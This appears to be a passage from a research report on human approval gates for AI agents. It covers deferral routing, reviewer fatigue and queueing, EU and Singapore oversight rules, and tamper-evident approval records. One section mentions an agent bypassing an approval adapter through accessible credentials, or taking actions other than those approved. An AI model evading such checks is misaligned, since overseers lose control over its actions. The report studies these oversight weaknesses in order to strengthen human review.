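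The comparison with random assignment comes closest to measuring the value of routing cases by expertise, because it keeps the team and everyone's workload roughly the same. It is harder to tell why DeCCaF beat an earlier learning-to-defer method. That method gave each case to the best expert who still had capacity, and it used a separate model for each expert, whereas DeCCaF learned about the whole team together. Either difference could explain the gain.

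DeCCaF needs only one expert's decision on each past case, so it suits a company whose log lists one approver per action. But it also needs a record of whether each decision was right, which an approval log doesn't include. The retailer might eventually learn that an approved price was bad, but it may never learn whether a refused one would have been fine.

Good routing can also make the best approver look worse, because an expert who gets the hardest cases will make more mistakes than one who gets the easy ones. A manager who compares their error rates may misjudge who is more skilled. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving everyone randomly chosen cases, so that a company can compare people fairly and update its estimates of their skill.

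### Experts who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models how an expert's accuracy changes with workload, whereas DeCCaF treats it as constant through the day. In the paper's system, FALCON, a simulated expert's accuracy first rises as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. Only cases sent to the expert cause fatigue. FALCON counts these cases and learns when to save the expert for later, within a limit on the expert's total workload.

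The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images. They averaged each method's accuracy over every division of the work, from the model labeling everything to the expert labeling everything. FALCON's average was between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On one set, they also varied how quickly the expert tired and trained every method on the same fatigue pattern. FALCON led by 0.8 points when the expert hardly tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue.

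Tracking fatigue therefore helps if people tire quickly, but the experts in these tests were all simulated. For one test, Zhang and colleagues based the fatigue curve on a study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They acknowledge that people tire in different ways and that some cases are more tiring than others.

The simulated expert also has no specialty, so at any given level of fatigue it has the same chance of being right about every image. FALCON therefore addresses when to ask a person, while DeCCaF addresses whom to ask, and neither paper tests a team of specialists who get tired.

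In both systems, the expert makes the decision, whereas the owner of an approval gate usually judges a proposal an agent has already made. Automation bias is more likely at a gate, so experts' accuracy when working on their own may overstate their accuracy as approvers.

### Automating as much as an error limit allows

A company might instead decide how many errors it can tolerate and automate as much as it can within that limit. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a workflow in which one model answers a question and a second model scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again using the second model's feedback. The company has to choose the minimum score for releasing an answer without human review, and how many attempts to allow before the question goes to an expert.

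Their method works like this:

1. The company lists possible rules, such as "release any answer that scores at least 0.95 within ten attempts".
2. It runs the workflow on pilot questions, and experts judge a fixed number of the answers that the rules would release.
3. A statistical test approves a rule only if there is strong evidence that its error rate is below the limit. The test is stricter when there are more rules, because one of them could pass by luck.
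4. The company uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, every question goes to an expert.

Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports. They required 90% confidence that no more than 5% of released answers would be wrong. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method automated 2.5% of questions on average. With 5,000, it automated 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

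With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved no rule in 27 of 30 repetitions and sent everything to experts. With 5,000 evaluations of the same AI workflow, it approved a strict rule, the same one each time, in 29 of 30 repetitions. That rule required a perfect score from the second model and released 25% of answers. Most of the experts' judgements were about answers released under looser rules, so they gave no evidence about the strict one.

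If the 5,000 evaluations were extra work, the company would need to process about 20,700 more questions before the reviews it saved offset that work. If its experts were already reviewing every answer, the evaluations would add almost no work.

The number of evaluations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between a rule's true error rate and the limit. In a simulation, 600 evaluations were enough for a gap of five percentage points, but a gap of one point took 16,300. On a harder set of financial questions, the method approved nothing at the 5% limit even with 800 evaluations, although the strict rule's error rate was 1.48% on the calibration questions. The rule may well have been within the limit, but there was too little evidence to approve it.

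Trusting the second model's scores without asking experts would be much easier. Releasing any answer that scored at least 0.95 five times in a row automated 76.9% of questions, but 5.72% of the released answers were wrong. This is slightly over the 5% limit, so a company that could accept 6% might prefer this rule. The strict rule's error rate was 1.2%, far below the limit. Cho and Sun considered only three minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00), so a score in between might have released more answers within the limit.

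The judgements in this study came from checking answers against a benchmark, not from experts at work, who might miss errors in the pilot answers. If they missed half, a rule with an 8% error rate would appear to have a 4% error rate, and the method could approve it. The guarantee also holds only if the models and the kind of questions stay the same, so a company would need new evaluations whenever it changed models.

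### How long requests wait

The cost of delay depends on how busy the approver is. The simplest model has one approver, requests that arrive at random and review times that vary widely around their average. If the approver can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, then:

mean time from request to decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

The delay depends on the approver's spare capacity, so it rises sharply as the approver gets busier. The table is for an approver who can handle ten requests an hour and a retailer that loses $10 for each hour a price change waits.

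| Requests per hour | Mean time to a decision | Delay cost per request | Total waiting added by one more request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | $2 | 24 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | $5 | 2.5 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | $20 | 40 hours |

At a 17% catch rate, the gate gains about $12 per change before counting the cost of delay. With that cost included, it gains $7 per change at eight requests an hour but loses $8 at 9.5, even though the approver is just as careful.

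The last column includes the waiting that a request causes for others. At eight requests an hour, an additional request waits half an hour and adds about two hours to the total wait of those behind it. With these costs, and if all requests are alike, the retailer does best to send about seven an hour. The approver would then be idle nearly 30% of the time, which keeps the queue short.

Sending everything to the best expert therefore conflicts with keeping work moving. Suppose the best approver catches 60% of harmful changes, a colleague catches 40%, and each can handle ten requests an hour. If all 9.5 requests that arrive each hour go to the best approver, the gate prevents $60 of the $100 expected loss per change, but delay costs $20. If the two split the requests evenly, the gate prevents only $50, but the mean time falls to 11 minutes and delay costs about $2, so the even split is better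 by about $8 per change.

Sending six an hour to the best approver and 3.5 to the colleague is better still, by about $2. If delay cost less than about $5.50 an hour, sending everything to the best approver would beat the even split. Meta tried to strike this kind of balance with its workload penalty for code reviewers.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that sends a case to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software outweighs the delay a review would cause. The rule estimates that delay from the number of similar cases already waiting, so a moderately risky price change might get a review on a quiet morning but not on the busy day before a promotion. They prove that this can work much better than using only software or only people, and in their simulations it also beat rules that ignored the queue.

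The rule also sends people some cases mainly to learn from their answers, with at most one such case waiting at a time. SmartPause has no such safeguard for the stages where it no longer requests human input.

### When errors come back to the queue

Review times also affect the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the time before a review starts:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × mean review time

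Here ρ is the share of time the approver is busy, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The simpler formula assumes v = 1. If every review took exactly six minutes, v would be 0, and at eight requests an hour the wait before review would fall from 24 minutes to 12.

Errors that get past a reviewer can make this variation much larger, because some tasks then need long repairs later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes the check and later takes more than two hours to fix on average. Using AI takes less of people's time on average, 51 minutes per task. But when tasks arrive at a rate of one every two hours, the mean wait before work starts is about 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it. AI shortens the wait only when people are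 already busy, with more than about 0.76 tasks arriving per hour.

A busy reviewer also has a reason to check less. Suppose a draft has a probability π of containing an error, an escaped error costs K, and each hour of checking costs θ, including the delay to other work. If checking removes risk at a rate κ, the first moments of checking are worthwhile only if:

π > θ / (κ × K)

As the queue grows, so does θ, the level of suspicion above which the reviewer should check a draft, so riskier drafts should go through unchecked. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common, and the extra work raises θ from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer with a 20% suspicion about a draft would check it before the increase but not after.

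On this view, the silent approvals that He and colleagues found could have been a reasonable response to a doubled workload. But the model assumes that reviewers can estimate the risk before reading closely, and the programmers who missed silent defects were often confident that their code was correct.

### Limits on the queue

If requests arrive as fast as the approver can handle them, waits keep growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total time that reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, so that pressure from the queue doesn't make reviews more superficial. It caps the hours actually spent because a limit on the number of cases would fail if the cases turned out harder than expected. Cases that don't fit within the cap still have to wait or go elsewhere.

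*SARC* (2026) requires software to refuse an action by default if nobody can review it in time. It treats the number of requests and the number of reviewers as a single design choice, since each depends on the other. If waits are too long, a company can add reviewers, send fewer actions to people or ban a type of action. The cost calculation counts good price changes that expire in the queue as wrongful refusals, even though no one reviewed them.

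### When more review lets more harm through

Costs and delays can make it sensible to review less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes a model in which extra review is also dangerous. The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Software gives each action a risk score, runs the actions that score below a threshold, and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer.

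The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions should go to review so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

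| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. In this model, sending one more dangerous action for review can't increase the total number let through, because even a tired reviewer catches 20%. Reviewing less therefore helps only if most of the actions the software leaves out are harmless.

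Turan makes clear that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer never tired, reviewing everything would let no dangerous action through. A separate analysis of the same actions assumed a reliable reviewer and penalized missing the most dangerous actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Under those assumptions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to review almost everything.

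The shape of the curve is also a guess. Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands later in a session, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. The model's reviewer also never recovers, so 125 requests in one afternoon have the same effect as 125 spread over a month. If reviewers took regular breaks, the safest share could be much closer to 100%.

The 64% and 72% figures don't apply to ordinary work, because Turan's labels mark 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, whereas only a small share of the retailer's price changes would be harmful. The labels were also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the actions in three different roles, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52.

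Turan suggests measuring the fatigue curve with real reviewers, and a company could collect similar data at its own gates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues do, while recording how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour and how long each decision takes. If nobody knows the right answer to a past case, reviewers would first judge it with plenty of time, and the company would compare those judgements with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. It could then limit the number of requests per reviewer. Above that limit, the system would slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

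## What laws and approval records establish about responsibility

The European Union's AI Act does not require companies to test their approvers by planting errors. Its oversight rules apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 sets out how the provider, the company that develops such a system, must design it for human oversight. Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organization that uses it.

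### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, from its online edition of the Act, lists what the design must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
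- stop the system safely.

None of these is an approval gate. A system could act immediately and still meet everything on the list if a person could monitor it, reverse its output and stop it.

Article 14 does require a gate for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Inspectors in Cymek's study searched for less time when they could see a colleague's marks.

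Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what makes an approver answerable. The article doesn't mention time for oversight, although "support" could include it. It also doesn't require a single owner for each action and lets deployers organize their own staff. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months.

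Neither article requires a deployer to measure how many bad actions its overseers catch. A company could train its staff and document the training without finding out whether they notice errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying both articles, which could make this clearer.

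### Which duties apply in December 2026

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

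Annex III includes recruitment, credit checks, and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't include pricing kitchen appliances, so the retailer's gates would be voluntary even after 2027. An insurer whose agents set life insurance premiums would have to comply, but the Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. An insurer that installed a pricing system in November 2027 and never changed its design might never have to meet Article 26 for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

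The retailer already has a training duty under the Act. From February 2025, the Act required companies that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The 2026 amendments weakened this to a duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

Human review can also affect whether text must be labeled under the Act's rules, which took effect in August 2026. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the duty to label AI-generated text apparently covers only text that no person has reviewed or edited. This gives companies a reason to have someone approve the text, whether or not that person reads it carefully.

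### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's approach is closer to an approval gate. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion of data. Overwriting 400 rows of a live price table would probably count as such an action. The framework divides responsibility among groups such as senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, which is less specific than naming an owner for each action.

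The framework also recommends regularly auditing whether human approvals are effective. This goes further than Articles 14 and 26, but companies are not legally required to follow the advice.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on how financial institutions should manage AI risk, including the risk from AI agents. The guidelines would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Institutions would be expected to assess the risk of each use of AI and set controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that risk. A bank would therefore have to decide for itself which of an agent's actions should wait for approval.

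### Why "Alice approved" proves little

If something goes wrong, investigators will look for evidence that the oversight took place. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log entry that reads "Alice approved". The entry identifies Alice, but not the version of the work she approved, the steps that led to it or the company policy in force at the time. If Alice is the retailer's pricing specialist, the entry doesn't show whether she saw the 400 prices that went live, an earlier draft or a one-line summary.

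Agents have made it harder to tie an approval to the action that follows. A programmer who approved a code change on GitHub usually also merged it from their own login, which linked the two. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen. The agent can then take a different action from the one the person approved, or act without any approval.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a more detailed record. Each gate specifies which action it protects, what capability the reviewer must have and what evidence the reviewer must see. When the reviewer decides, the software stores:

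- the reviewer's identity and credentials
- the decision and its time
- a copy of the evidence on the screen
- the version of the policy in force
- a hash of the exact work approved, which is a short code that changes if any part of the work changes.

These records go into a ledger that the software can add to but not alter. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential that permits the final action. It acts only if the record passes four checks. The table applies these checks to the retailer's database write.

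| Check | What must be true | What the adapter would block |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The write passed the database owner's gate on the route it actually took | A write that only the pricing specialist approved, or one sent through an urgent route that skipped the gate |
| Policy and ledger | The owner decided under the policy version and ledger state fixed when this run began | An approval given under last month's policy |
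| Exact action | The 400 rows match the hash in the record | A table in which an agent changed one oven's price after the approval |
| Reuse or automation | An earlier approval still fits the same evidence and policy, and its reviewer's credentials are still valid; an automatic rule has passed its declared checks | Reuse of the spring promotion's approval after the owner lost access to the database |

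The database owner can also edit the table at the gate. The record then holds hashes of the original table, the edit and the edited table, and the adapter accepts only the edited table. When the software reuses an old decision, it writes a new record that points to the original, so an investigator can see that nobody looked at the table this time.

The four checks show that an eligible person approved these rows, but not that the rows were right. All four would still pass if the owner approved an oven at $45 instead of $450.

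The design also fails if the agent can access the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that programming tools such as Claude Code typically run commands in an environment where the user's own credentials are accessible, so an agent could bypass the adapter. A company would have to block that access for the checks to be effective.

### What 271,035 past decisions showed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design by converting 271,035 past decisions from public records into their format and replaying them. The decisions concerned code changes written by agents, machine translations that people had edited for Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant.

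The replay reproduced the same hash for all 252,386 decisions with a stored piece of work, so the format can preserve what was approved in quite different kinds of work. The adapter controlled no real actions, so the replay doesn't show whether it would have stopped a bad one.

The researchers also calculated how many reviews the software could have skipped by reusing earlier decisions or applying automatic rules. They then compared the software's answers with what people had decided.

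| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped through reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reviews skipped through reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

The software rarely reused approvals for code because the repository, policy, test results and changes all had to match. For translations, it matched only the source text, language pair and policy, not the machine translation itself, so it could apply an approval of a good translation to a bad one. This may explain part of the disagreement, although people also judge the same text differently, and the recorded human decision wasn't necessarily right.

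The retailer would face the same choice. If it reused approvals for any price table with the same products and discount, it would skip more reviews, but it could miss that a supplier had raised its minimum price. If it also required the contracts and stock levels to match, it would rarely find an earlier approval to reuse.

The records did help the researchers trace extra disagreement between the software and human reviewers to one rule, because each record named the rule behind the decision. That rule let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed checks on terminology and structure. Adding it let the software skip another 8.2% of reviews, and in about 63% of these the person had decided differently. An ordinary log that listed these translations only as "approved" would not have shown which rule caused the disagreement.

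Other parts of the design have had less testing. None of the public records included proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers made up credentials to test whether the software rejected invalid ones. They tested the route check on 999 artificial workflows, some with a missing or wrong gate, and it classified all of them correctly. They did not compare the design with an approval system in use, such as GitHub's, so it is unknown how many failures the design would prevent.

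### Whether the decision controls the action

A record made before an action also can't show what happened afterwards. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents complete the actions a person approves and skip those the person rejects. They checked the resulting data instead of trusting the agent's account.

In one test, three models each ran 100 customer-service tasks twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action, but the models left 7 of the 300 approved tasks unfinished. In one, the agent cancelled one of two orders and then asked again about the other, which the person had already approved. Some of the delays were reasonable, such as when an agent found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it.

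The software around the models caused larger failures. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows built with n8n, a tool that connects apps into automated processes. They tested each workflow with both an "approve" and a "reject" response, intercepting its messages to outside services so that the tests had no real effects. In 4 of the 59 workflows they could compare, the protected action ran even after a rejection. Three of these never checked the person's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed its rejection path but still set the item's status to "Approved".

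Each of these four workflows was designed with an approval gate, and a log could have correctly recorded that a person clicked "reject". The researchers selected workflows with approval steps they could interpret, so 4 in 59 isn't an estimate of how often this happens at work.

Approved actions can also fail to run. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, some workflows failed to schedule an approved step after a pause, and 336 of 672 approved actions never ran. These were repeated tests of 42 proposals, chosen to expose the fault, and all 672 actions ran after the software was repaired. In Google's toolkit for agents, when a person approved two actions in one reply, only one ran. The retailer could have valid approvals for two batches of prices and still find one batch unchanged on Friday.

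An approval can also go out of date without any change to the action. Deng and colleagues had a person approve bank transfers on the condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another authorized payment then reduced the balance, but the agent software made the transfers anyway. The four checks in *Guarded Commits* might not catch this, because they compare the action with the record, and the action was the one the person had approved. The retailer has the same problem if the specialist approves a price cut on the condition that a competitor keeps its own price low. The software would have to test that condition again just before publishing the new price.

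### What a signature covers

*Guarded Commits* allows only one source for the decision at each gate: a person, a reused decision or an automatic rule. The retailer could treat adopting the prices and writing them to the database as two actions, each with its own gate and owner. But the design would need an extension to require both the pricing specialist and the database owner to approve the same write, or to support the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave joint approvals to future work, since a company would also have to decide whether the reviewers were independent and what happens if they disagree.

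*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow that requires two people to sign. An agent at a large industrial company drafts documents that explain how software systems are designed. Each document lists the agent as its author until an expert has reviewed it. It then carries the expert's name, and under the workflow's rules, signing transfers responsibility to the expert.

The architect who wrote the document with the agent signs to confirm that the diagrams, reasons for decisions and component names are correct. The chief architect or the system's owner signs to confirm that the design fits the company's other systems. A revision history also shows which reviewer asked for each change. The retailer could likewise have the database owner sign for "correct rows, backup tested" and the pricing specialist sign for "prices within supplier contracts". An investigator would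 then know which of them was supposed to notice a price below the contract minimum.

Such a rule lets a company decide who has to answer to colleagues for a document. It is less certain whether the signer also feels responsible, or has checked the work well enough to deserve the responsibility. Klatt and colleagues had 13 architects and engineers generate and review a document in about 30 minutes, then interviewed them. One felt no ownership because "there was no input from my side", while another's sense of ownership depended on reviewing and signing. The researchers conclude that review and signing turn a draft into something a person owns. This is plausible but rests on a few interviews, and they didn't compare people who signed with people who didn't.

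In the exercise, nine of the 13 participants found or suspected an error. The other four lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review the document. One draft described the wrong component. A participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting such a document properly would take at least a day, far longer than the session allowed. A signature would not show whether the reviewer had spent 30 minutes or a full day on it.

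Eleven of the 13 said they would not accept a document that no person had reviewed. But one warned that polished documents can tempt people to skip the review, and requiring a signature can't prevent that. The study took place at one company, and its first author built the workflow and helped evaluate it.

### What a complete record leaves open

If the retailer adopted all of this, its record would show that someone using the database owner's account approved these exact 400 rows at 10:14 on Thursday, under the current policy. It would also show the evidence that was on the screen and that the same rows went live. If the retailer protects its accounts properly, this record would be good evidence of who approved what, and on what basis.

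The record wouldn't show that the owner read or understood the rows. It also wouldn't include anything that happened off screen, such as a phone call in which the head of retail told the owner to hurry. A valid credential shows that the company considered the owner qualified, but that may only mean that someone added the owner's name to a list two years ago.

It is often easier to show from a record that a review wasn't careful than to show that it was. If the owner approved 400 rows within ten seconds of receiving them, they can't have checked each row. If they took ten minutes, they may have checked every row or been doing something else. The programmers who missed silent defects had run tests and were often confident, so even a record of active checking doesn't establish that a person understood the problem.

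The company could ask the owner to write a sentence about what they checked. This would give investigators something specific to examine, but a busy owner might paste in the same sentence every time. Planting errors and counting how many the owner catches would give better evidence of how well they usually check. It still couldn't establish whether the owner understood this particular table, since someone who catches 80% of planted errors misses 20%.

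A detailed record can also protect the approver. Suppose the supplier complains that an oven went on sale below its contract minimum, and the log shows that the pricing specialist approved the price. If the log contains only the specialist's name and a time, the specialist looks careless. If it also contains a copy of the approval screen, and that screen showed the old and new prices but no contract limits, the retailer also has to ask who designed the screen without them.
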